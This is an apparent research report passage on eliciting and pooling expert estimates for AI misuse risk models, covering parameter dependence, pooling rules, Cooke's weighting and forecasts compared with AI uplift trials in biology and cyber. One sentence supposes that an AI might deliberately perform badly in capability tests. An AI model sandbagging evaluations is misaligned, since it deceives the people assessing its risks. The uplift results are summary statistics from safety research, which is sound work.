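If the median damage is $10 million a year, the 90% interval runs from about $900,000 to $117 million with independent factors, and from $41,000 to $2.4 billion with fully correlated ones. The median and every expert's answers about each factor are the same in both cases. Full correlation is unrealistic, and a lognormal distribution allows impossible probabilities above 100%. But compared with independence, even a modest correlation of 0.3 cuts the lower end of the interval to about a third, roughly triples the upper end, and almost quadruples the mean.

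Some parameters may be negatively related, which narrows the interval. If AI draws many amateurs into cybercrime, the number of attackers will rise while their average chance of success falls. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles warn in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* that links between uncertainties have complex and often unexpected effects on a model's output.

Errors in factors that a safeguard doesn't affect still cancel out of its relative risk reduction, however strongly they are linked.

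### How SaferAI handles dependence

SaferAI's modellers account for links between the steps of an attack by asking experts to estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming that the attacker has completed the previous one. Multiplying these estimates gives the right probability for the whole attack, even if the steps are strongly linked.

Asking experts for the probability of success at each step, given success at the earlier steps, works only if they picture the attackers who got that far. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate at the first step is 60%. Three quarters of those who pass it are skilled, so the average rises to 75% at the second step and, by the same process, to 84% at the third. The chance of passing all three is 60% × 75% × 84%, or 38%. An expert who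 pictures the original mix of attackers at every step would answer 60% each time, which gives 22%.

Murray and colleagues argue that assuming success at the previous step is enough, because an attack fails if any step fails. Strictly, an expert estimating step three also has to remember that the attacker has passed step one. An expert who considers only step two would answer 75% instead of 84%.

Estimating every factor for a given level of AI ability accounts for another source of dependence. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, and experts consider both when they imagine an AI that can solve a certain benchmark task. If modellers don't know how capable the next AI model will be, they can draw an ability level at random in each run of the simulation and then use the estimates for that level, so that the factors tend to rise and fall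 together.

Drawing all the values in a run from one randomly chosen expert links the factors too, because it combines that expert's high estimates with one another. However, the computer still draws each factor independently from the expert's distributions. If an expert's estimates of five factors are each uncertain threefold, the product will be uncertain twelvefold, even if the expert believes that all five will be high or low together. The expert cannot express that belief, because each question covers only one factor. If all nine experts gave identical answers, drawing from one expert at a time would add no dependence.

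In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not directly link the chance of success to the number of actors. More people would probably try an attack that is more likely to work. The benchmark level accounts for part of this relationship because both estimates can rise with the AI's ability, but at any given level the simulation can still combine a very high chance of success with very few attackers.

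Murray and colleagues' cyber models also treat every step as a complete success or a complete failure. Real attackers might break in but leave traces that make them easier to catch later, or steal only some of the files they wanted. They note that their models leave out how a partial success at one step can change the chance of success at another, or the victim's recovery costs. Some steps also happen more than once. Attackers who have found a way to move from one machine to another can often reuse it, but the expert has to combine all these moves into a single probability.

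In their work on phishing, Jackson and colleagues describe Bayesian networks whose variables can have more than two states. For example, the quality of AI-written attack code could be poor, adequate or expert-level, which would allow for partial success. The drawback is that more states require more estimates. If a step depends on three earlier variables with three states each, experts have 27 combinations to consider.

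When an attack has alternative routes, SaferAI's formula assumes they are independent. If attackers have a 50% chance of getting in by tricking an employee and a 50% chance of getting in through a software flaw, the formula gives a 75% chance that at least one works. But if the same skilled people succeed at both and everyone else fails at both, the chance is still only 50%. Ignoring this kind of dependence overstates the risk when one success is enough and understates it when every step has to succeed.

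The same error could also affect all nine of SaferAI's models. If testers fail to bring out an AI's full abilities, or if the AI deliberately performs badly in tests, every estimate based on its benchmark results will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this happening would matter more than any other parameter in a model that included it.

### Asking experts about dependence

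*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews ways to elicit dependence between quantities from experts. It defines two quantities as independent for an expert if learning one would not change the expert's estimate of the other, so two experts can disagree about whether a dependence exists.

One method is to ask for conditional quantiles. An expert who has given a distribution for the number of ransomware groups could be asked, "Suppose you learned that AI doubles the chance of breaking into a firm. What would your 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number of groups be?" A larger shift from the expert's original percentiles indicates a stronger dependence between the two parameters.

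Elicitors can ask a shorter question that uses medians: "If AI raises the chance of a break-in by more than your median estimate, what is the probability that the number of groups is also above your median?" An answer of 50% means the expert sees no link, a higher answer means a positive link, and a lower answer means a negative link.

To use the answer in a simulation, the modeller needs a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. It determines how often high values occur together without changing the distribution of either quantity. With a Gaussian copula, which links quantities in the way that correlated bell curves are linked, a probability p that the second quantity is above its median gives a correlation of:

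ρ = sin(π × (p − 0.5))

An answer of 60% gives a correlation of about 0.3, and 70% gives about 0.6. If an expert answers 60% for every pair in the five-factor example, the uncertainty of the product rises from a factor of 12 to a factor of almost 40, even though 60% sounds like weak dependence.

Experts can also state a rank correlation directly, from −1 to 1. But two copulas with the same rank correlation can behave very differently in the extremes, and a Gaussian copula does not model dependence that strengthens in the extremes. That could matter for catastrophes, which may happen when many things go wrong at once. Werner and colleagues describe a method for such cases. Experts list what could make one loss extremely large, then estimate how likely each cause is to make a second loss extreme too. The actuaries who tried it reportedly found it easy.

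The last option is to add the shared cause to the model, as the table of skilled attackers and novices does. Experts estimate how many attackers are skilled, then the bypass probability and the chance of success for each group. This seems the most natural way to handle links between events, because experts can picture a skilled attacker more easily than a correlation. But it roughly doubles the number of questions and doesn't account for differences within each group.

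The number of possible links between parameters grows quickly as parameters are added. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop report that five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45. If the links in SaferAI's ten-factor ransomware model also varied with the AI's ability, experts would have to judge 225 links on top of the 50 estimates they already give. Most current models assume that parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. But they also warn that estimates of the links can be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose.

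### How well people judge dependence

The evidence on how to elicit dependence is mixed. In an experiment by Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, summarised by Werner and colleagues, business students judged how pairs of quantities were related, such as height and weight or two share prices. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth of six methods for accuracy and among the worst for coherence, meaning that the answers often contradicted one another mathematically. In another experiment, giving people a table of joint probabilities greatly improved their answers.

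Revie, Bedford and Walls compared five methods of eliciting dependence between pairs of quantities, such as male and female life expectancy. People did best when they learned the value of one quantity and gave new percentiles for the other. They did worst when asked how much less uncertain they would be, and often reported no link or a negative one where the data showed a positive link. This favours asking for conditional quantiles over asking more abstract questions. However, the review finds that direct questions about correlations can work well, even though nobody can observe a correlation in a single case.

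People also confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. In the example with 1,000 attackers, 92% of those who succeed despite the filter are skilled, but only 12% of skilled attackers succeed. An expert who has read many reports about successful attacks could easily give the first figure when asked for the second.

The most encouraging result comes from hydrology. In *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues (2025) asked seven experts how flood peaks in ten tributaries of the Meuse were related. The experts drew a network and gave correlations only for the links they had drawn, and software calculated the rest of the 45 pairwise correlations. The software also prevented them from entering correlations that could not all be true together. For instance, if one river always rises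 with a second and the second always rises with a third, the first must always rise with the third.

All seven experts produced correlations that closely resembled the observed ones. Rongen and colleagues could check nine of the tributaries against 106 past flood events. Ten tributaries have as many pairs as the ten factors in SaferAI's ransomware model, so the number of pairs alone need not rule out a similar exercise for that model. But hydrologists know which rivers are close together and have seen the same storm flood several of them, whereas experts on AI misuse have no comparable experience of how the number of attackers and their success rates change together.

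### Using bounds instead

Modellers can also calculate how much the result would change across all plausible dependences between parameters. *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs* (2018) describes this approach for a model with six uncertain inputs. The dependence was known for only two of the 15 pairs of inputs. For the other 13, experts helped to set limits on the correlations, and a computer searched within those limits for the worst result. The search covered only Gaussian copulas, so it might have missed worse results from dependence that strengthens at extreme values.

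Bounds seem the better choice when experts can say little about a link beyond its direction and the decision would be the same at either limit. Suppose a company will release a model only if the chance of more than $1 billion in annual damage is below 5%. In the five-factor example with a median of $10 million, the model meets this condition unless the correlation exceeds about 0.63. The panel then only has to judge whether one factor being above its median would give another more than a 72% chance of being above its own, rather than agree on an exact correlation.

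Bounds are much less useful for the filter in the first example. If the modeller knows only that 20% of attackers get past it and that 6% would succeed with the AI's help, the number of successful attacks could be anywhere from zero to 60, so the filter could prevent all of them or none. Even if the modeller assumes that people who get past the filter are at least as likely to succeed as everyone else, it could still prevent anywhere from none to 80% of successful attacks. In this case it is better to ask experts how often people who get past the filter succeed.

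## Combining divergent estimates

Experts can give different answers even to a perfectly worded question, but a risk model usually needs a single answer. Analysts get one by pooling, or combining the experts' estimates or distributions. When the experts differ by orders of magnitude, the choice of pooling rule can determine whether a safeguard looks worth its cost.

### The main rules

Suppose n experts give probabilities p₁ to pₙ for the same event. The analyst gives each expert a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The linear pool is the weighted average:

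P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With whole distributions, the analyst averages the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value.

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities of the event and its opposite add up to 1:

P = G / (G + H), where G = p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ and H = (1 − p₁)^w₁ × … × (1 − pₙ)^wₙ

With distributions, the analyst multiplies the experts' curves in the same way and rescales the area under the result to 1.

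In quantile averaging, each pooled percentile is the average of the experts' values for that percentile. The median is the middle answer. Performance weights, as in Cooke's protocol, give more influence to experts who did well on test questions, usually in a linear pool.

Three experts might put the annual probability of a catastrophic attack at 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%. The table shows the result of pooling these estimates with equal weights and how it changes if one expert gives a different answer.

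| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer rises to 20% | Lowest answer falls to 0.00001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 3.4% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The linear pool is 34 times the median, although both rows combine the same expert opinions. If the attack would cause $10 billion of damage, a safeguard that halves its probability prevents an expected $168 million of damage a year under the linear pool and $5 million under the median. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, it is justified only under the linear pool.

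The linear pool makes sense if one of the three experts is right and the analyst has no idea which. A one-in-three chance that the true figure is 10% puts the overall probability above 3%. The logarithmic pool suits a case where all three experts give noisy estimates of the same value and are as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low, but a single estimate of zero forces the pool to zero. The median protects against a typing error or an eccentric expert, but it is also unaffected by the size of the highest estimate, even when the expert who gave it is the only one who knows the subject.

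### Two intervals that do not overlap

Suppose two experts estimate how many attacks a ransomware group will attempt in a year with AI. One thinks the group will avoid police attention and gives a 90% interval of 150 to 250. The other thinks it will spend all the time it saves on more attacks and gives 550 to 650. If both distributions are bell curves, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Mean | 90% interval | Chance of 350 to 450 attempts |
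|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 400 | 161 to 639 | Almost 0% |
| Logarithmic pool | 400 | 350 to 450 | 90% |
| Quantile averaging | 400 | 350 to 450 | 90% |

The linear pool keeps two peaks, at 200 and 600. The other two rules put nearly all the probability around 400, where each expert put less than a one-in-a-million chance. The experts disagree about how criminals behave, and neither account implies a value near 400. An estimate near 400 could be right if they had instead used different imperfect data to estimate the same thing.

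The logarithmic pool also gives more weight to the expert with the narrower interval. If the second expert had answered 500 to 700, the logarithmic pool would run from about 217 to 343, much closer to the first expert's interval than the 325 to 475 that quantile averaging would give. Experts tend to give intervals that are too narrow, so a narrow interval is a poor reason to give someone more influence.

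If every expert is well calibrated, the linear pool produces a distribution that is too wide. When experts give ranges that are too narrow, the extra width usually helps. The linear pool seems the safest default for a risk model that needs the mean and the upper tail.

### What the AI studies chose

SaferAI draws one expert at random for each run of its simulation, which amounts to an equal-weight linear pool. Murray and colleagues warn against the alternative of averaging the experts' best guesses. People tend to report the most likely value, and an average of most likely values does not correspond to any useful feature of the pooled distribution. For the five simulated experts in their methodology paper, however, they took a simple average of the estimates.

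The biorisk survey by Williams and colleagues and the worm survey by Halstead and Righetti both report medians. Halstead and Righetti cite research in which a group's average or median was consistently more accurate than individual estimates. They also mention a recent study suggesting that a small number of skilled traders account for much of the accuracy of prediction markets, which would be a reason to give some experts' estimates more weight than others.

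These choices make the studies' headline numbers hard to compare. SaferAI's estimate of expected damage is a mean across experts, while the worm survey's is the median of the respondents' expected damages. If nine experts expected annual damage of $1, $2, $3, $5, $10, $20, $50, $200 and $1,000 million, the median would be $10 million and the mean $143 million. Two studies that collected identical answers could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of about 14.

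The difference is probably large in practice too. In SaferAI's human panel, the mean risk with AI is above the 75th percentile of the simulated results. In the later biorisk survey by Parry and colleagues, the published median is 0.3%, and the top quarter of respondents answered 1% or more. The mean could be as low as 0.33%, but it would be at least 1.3% if that top quarter averaged 5%. If researchers published every respondent's anonymised answers, readers could combine them using whichever rule they prefer.

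Equal weighting also requires deciding who counts as a separate expert. If SaferAI added its five simulated experts to the nine human ones, a single language model would have 36% of the weight. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human ones, so including them would lower the pooled risk estimate without any new evidence about attackers.

### Cooke's classical model

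Cooke calculates performance weights with a method called the classical model. Its test questions, known as seed questions, can also concern events whose outcome the organisers will soon learn. The method works as follows:

1. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question and every real question.
2. The analyst counts how many true answers fall below the expert's 5th percentile, between the 5th and 50th, between the 50th and 95th, and above the 95th. For a well-calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
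3. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck.
4. The information score measures how narrow the expert's distributions are, compared with a flat distribution over a range that covers everyone's answers.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.
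6. The analyst combines the answers to the real questions in a linear pool with these weights.

The calibration score comes from a standard statistical test. If N is the number of seed questions, s is the observed share in each of the four bins and e is the expected share, then:

D = sum of s × ln(s / e) over the four bins

calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2ND)

Here χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The following invented experts have each answered 20 seed questions, with their misses split evenly between too high and too low:

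| Expert | True answers inside the 90% interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 51% |
| B | 16 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 48% |
| C | 12 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 1% |

Expert C's distributions are the most informative but get very little weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. With a cut-off of 0.05, C would get no weight. This weighting stops experts from gaining influence by giving very narrow intervals.

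Luck also affects the weights. A well-calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so if two such experts are equally informative, one will get at least three times the other's weight about a third of the time.

### Does performance weighting work?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weighting did better in 32 of the studies when scored on the same seed questions that had determined the weights. That test is too easy, so they also set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weighting still did better in 26 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information.

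The advantage of performance weighting came from narrower distributions. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but their calibration was only about 75% as good. This trade-off may be acceptable to someone who wants a typical value, but it is less suitable for estimating the harm from AI misuse, where most of the expected damage may come from outcomes above the 90% interval.

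The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that the case for the classical model rested on scoring it with the same questions used to set its weights. When he left out one seed question at a time and tested the pool on that question, he found no consistent advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weighting. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the test then scores the pool on that same question.

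Cooke has a point about the bias, and holding out more questions reduces it. But Colson and Cooke's held-out questions came from the same sets as those used to calculate the weights. Their result shows that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on similar ones. Whether the advantage carries over to the real questions depends on how closely they resemble the seed questions.

### Seed questions for AI misuse

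AI benchmarks are a convenient source of seed questions because they have definite answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used them to test panels of simulated experts. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. For the two most advanced language models they tested, the estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average, and their correlation with the true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. Across the benchmarks, the panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

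Most of the panels' accuracy came from what they knew about the particular AI agents in the questions. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of both agents and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. Knowledge of particular agents is useful for estimating what an AI can do, but it is little evidence that a panellist understands criminals. Lorenz and Fritz treat success on such questions as a necessary condition for trusting an estimator, and acknowledge that nobody can observe the true probability that a given kind of attacker succeeds.

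Seed questions about AI progress have a similar problem. Most of the experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues did not expect AI to match the best virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Using that forecast as a seed question would give more weight to experts who expect rapid progress. They may well be right about AI without knowing how many people want to start an epidemic.

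A better approach would be to use different seed questions, and different weights, for each kind of parameter:

| Parameter | Possible seed question |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers and attempts | How many victims will a ransomware gang list on its website next quarter? |
| Success at technical steps | What share of novices will complete a task in a coming uplift study? |
| Bypass probability | How many hours will a red team need to get past a new filter? |
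| Damage | What losses will a recently attacked company report in its annual accounts? |

Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions for uplift studies in advance, and suggest comparing their models with data from companies that track cyberattacks. They warn that it is hard to attribute a change in attacks to AI when AI models and attacks are both changing quickly. This problem matters less for a seed question, because an expert can predict the number of attacks without explaining it. But a good prediction would show only that the expert understands attackers, not that they can judge how AI changes attackers' behaviour.

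The "known" answers may also be wrong. One dataset that Halstead and Righetti consulted lists the damage from the 2004 MyDoom worm as $67 billion, which they consider a substantial overestimate. If organisers treated that figure as correct, a knowledgeable expert would lose points for rejecting it. Questions about future counts from a named source avoid this problem because everyone knows in advance which figure will be used as the answer.

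For biological attacks, seed questions about motives may be impossible to find. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions a 2014 project that asked specialists for the probability of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Organisers of a new panel can't wait a decade to score such forecasts, and a decade with few or no attacks would provide little evidence of whether an expert who had said 1% was more accurate than one who had said 0.1%.

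Without suitable seed questions, researchers sometimes weight whole groups on other grounds. On biological catastrophes over the next century, the median superforecaster gives about the same estimate as experts in the 15th to 20th percentile of their group. *The Returns to Science* finds the superforecasters more credible because people with low forecasts were better at predicting other people's forecasts, those with high forecasts showed signs of pessimism, and the limited track record favours superforecasters. These are reasons to take the lower estimates seriously, but they seem too weak to justify ignoring the experts, partly because someone can be very good at predicting other people's opinions about pandemics without knowing much about pandemics.

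### When not to pool

Some estimates diverge only because respondents interpreted the question differently, and pooling them would average answers to different questions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with simulated experts, one estimate differed systematically from the human panel's. The written reasons showed that the question was ambiguous about which conditions to assume, and the estimates were consistent after the researchers clarified it.

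Other disagreements are about how the world works. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists disagreed about how much of the risk of catastrophe to attribute to AI. Those with high estimates thought AI would be so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while those with low estimates saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. An average of their answers would represent neither view and would hide what they disagree about.

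The alternative is to report a separate result for each camp, or for each answer to a crux, a question on which the overall disagreement depends. Halstead and Righetti identify two cruxes in their worm survey: how willing states are to release a worm, and how capable mid-level attackers are. Their published medians make it possible to see what happens when one group's views on willingness are combined with another's on capability. The table shows the approximate annual chance of a major worm attack, without further AI progress:

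| Willingness according to | Authors' capability estimates | Experts' capability estimates | Superforecasters' capability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 12% | 7% | 26% |
| Experts | 46% | 38% | 61% |

Changing the capability estimates alters the result by less than a factor of four, but changing the willingness estimates can alter it ten- to thirteenfold. Most of the disagreement about the baseline is therefore about who would want to release a worm, which neither a benchmark nor an uplift study can settle. A single pooled figure of, say, 20% would hide this and be harder to update if intelligence agencies learned more about states' intentions.

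Jackson and colleagues make a similar case for keeping several risk models with different assumptions. If the models agree, their shared result deserves more confidence, and if they disagree, the differences show which assumptions matter most. Jackson and colleagues also suggest taking an average of the models weighted by predictive skill, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. This has produced well-calibrated weather forecasts with narrower ranges than the unweighted models gave. But models of AI catastrophes have almost no outcomes from which to calculate the weights, unlike weather models, whose predictions can be checked every day.

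### One decision from several answers

Reporting a separate estimate for each camp doesn't settle whether a company should release a model. Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which regulators would compare a risk model's results with a risk threshold set in advance. If the results are a table of nine different probabilities, some may be above the threshold and others below it. Whoever then makes the decision is implicitly giving weights to the camps.

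Instead of pooling estimates, a regulator could adopt a rule, such as requiring a safeguard if any expert's estimate exceeds the threshold. Jackson and colleagues think that enforcing thresholds may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguards to work on first. But a rule based on the highest estimate lets one expert determine the outcome, and it tends to become stricter as the panel grows, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone with an extreme view.

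Often the decision maker needs only a rough idea of the weights. In the earlier example, a safeguard costing $50 million a year halves the probability of a $10 billion attack, so it pays for itself if that probability is above 1%. The experts' estimates were 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%. If the decision maker divides the remaining weight equally between the two lower estimates, the safeguard is worth buying whenever the 10% estimate gets a weight above about one in ten. People who disagree about whether that expert's weight should be 20% or 60% can therefore agree to buy it.

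## Expert estimates compared with controlled trials and later results

Comparing more estimates with measured results would help researchers decide how much weight to give an expert. In 2025 they made this comparison for one important parameter, how much AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. One team ran a controlled trial, and another asked experts and superforecasters to predict its results.

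### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone and had to find out for themselves which methods and materials to use.

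The three core tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids, and produce a virus that cannot replicate on its own. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks, as did four in the AI group (5.2%).

A difference of one person is almost no evidence either way. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's size assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because far fewer did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of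 detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so these results are a little more informative. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling plasmids | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
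| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The clearest benefit was in cell culture, though even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%), and people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore compatible with a modest benefit, and perhaps a doubling, but hardly with a fivefold increase.

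The results also show how strongly the steps of an attack can depend on each other. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so anyone who managed both virus production and plasmid assembly had completed all three core tasks. If success at those two had been independent, about two people in each group would have managed both. Instead, five and four did, presumably because the same able people did well at both. A modeller who multiplied the separate success rates would have underestimated how many people in each group completed all three tasks.

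### What forecasters expected

While the trial's results were still unknown, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. The table compares the median forecasts with the trial planners' assumption and the result:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
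| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The planners were further off than the median respondent, even though they had consulted experts and run pilot tests. Virologists may have forgotten how hard basic laboratory work is for a beginner. The ranking of the groups is uncertain, however, because there were only 17 virologists. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the respondents, the order stayed the same in a little over 75% of cases. They also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. Of the 15 most accurate people, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

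The forecasters were clearly wrong about the success rate with AI. Their forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. But their ratio of 2.3 is inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial does not show that they were wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. The virologists' ratio of 1.3 is close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives for the core tasks. That may well be luck, and the ratio of two median estimates can differ from the median of the virologists' individual ratios. An expert can be badly wrong about how often attackers succeed but still be roughly right about the ratio, which determines a safeguard's relative risk reduction.

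The forecasters changed their estimates of catastrophic risk only slightly, although novices with AI had succeeded a fifth as often as expected. The median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters' answers about hypothetical repeats of the trial suggest why a fivefold increase in novices' success rate only about doubled the forecast. The median forecast of annual risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. These figures lie close to a straight line, with each extra percentage point of success adding about 0.02 percentage points to the risk, and a risk of about 0.2% remaining even if no novice succeeded. The question covered accidental releases from laboratories as well as attacks, so much of the risk had nothing to do with novices.

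The forecasts were also much closer together in the second survey, but by then respondents had seen one another's answers as well as the trial result. Showing only the result to a random half of them would have separated the two effects.

### AI passed the tests years early

Although forecasters expected too much from AI in the laboratory, they underestimated its performance on tests. Most of the biorisk panel that Williams and colleagues surveyed did not expect AI to match the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. AI had probably also achieved strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats, the second level in the survey.

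The panel's median expert had said that AI passing the virology test would raise the annual risk of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues' respondents answered after AI had passed the test, and their median estimate was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of the outbreak. The two panels had different members, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. But it is a reason to doubt that a conditional forecast predicts what similar people will believe once the condition is met.

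The worm survey's forecasts also look too late. Halstead and Righetti asked when the AI ability in their scenario, which lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits, would arrive. In their summary, they give medians of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters. (For the survey's first wave, the body of their report gives 2032 and 2030.)

In April 2026, Anthropic previewed its Mythos model. An earlier Anthropic model had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Mythos also developed an exploit that takes full control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by a user. This exploit would have met Halstead and Righetti's definition of an elite exploit if enough machines ran FreeBSD.

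Halstead and Righetti did not think their condition had been met when they finished the report. Expert teams with very large computing budgets had produced the results, and nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But Halstead and Righetti had difficulty ruling out that such a version would meet the condition, and they now consider both median dates conservative.

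Restricted access may not keep this ability from attackers for long. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight equivalent of the April model would appear between August and November 2026. According to Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations have access to that later version. Researchers would have to run a trial with moderately skilled hackers to find out whether they can build elite exploits with a model this capable.

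Forecasting an AI capability too late does less damage to SaferAI's method than overestimating uplift. Its experts estimate the effect of an AI that can solve a given task, regardless of when that AI arrives. If it arrives five years earlier than forecast, analysts can still use the same estimates. But if solving the task helps attackers less than the experts assumed, every estimate that depends on that assumption will be too high.

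### Trials of newer models

Several studies have since tested people on written or computer-based tasks, where AI helps much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code for biological problems. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's description of them as 4.16 times more accurate is based on an odds ratio, while their accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, which required long answers about virology.

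The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared how well non-experts with and without AI wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This figure is easy to misread because it compares odds, not success rates. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% succeeded with it, or 2.7 times the success rate.

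Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Four people in the Active Site trial also succeeded at such tasks with AI. Estimating uplift also requires knowing how many similar people succeed without it.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates instead of novices. The biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked for 18 critical mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for ten people using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for ten using Opus 4.5, both earlier models. Because the groups were small and their conditions differed slightly, a difference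 of one mistake may mean little. The Mythos group did significantly better than the six people with only the internet, but nobody produced a protocol without critical mistakes.

Risk models use the chance of success, which is hard to work out from an average number of mistakes. If the 18 mistakes were independent and equally likely, an average of 6.6 would give a 0.03% chance of avoiding all of them, and an average of 4.3 would give a 0.7% chance. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and at 1.8 the chance would be 15%. Real mistakes are not independent, but the calculation shows how a steady fall in the average could barely change the chance of success for a long time and then raise it sharply. Anthropic also stresses that even experts would find a perfect protocol difficult to carry out.

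*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) provides the best evidence on how newer models would do in the Active Site trial. It reanalyses the chats and laboratory notebooks of the participants who had AI, concentrating on plasmid assembly. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which is a purely computational problem. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded. Twelve of those 29 (41%) did.

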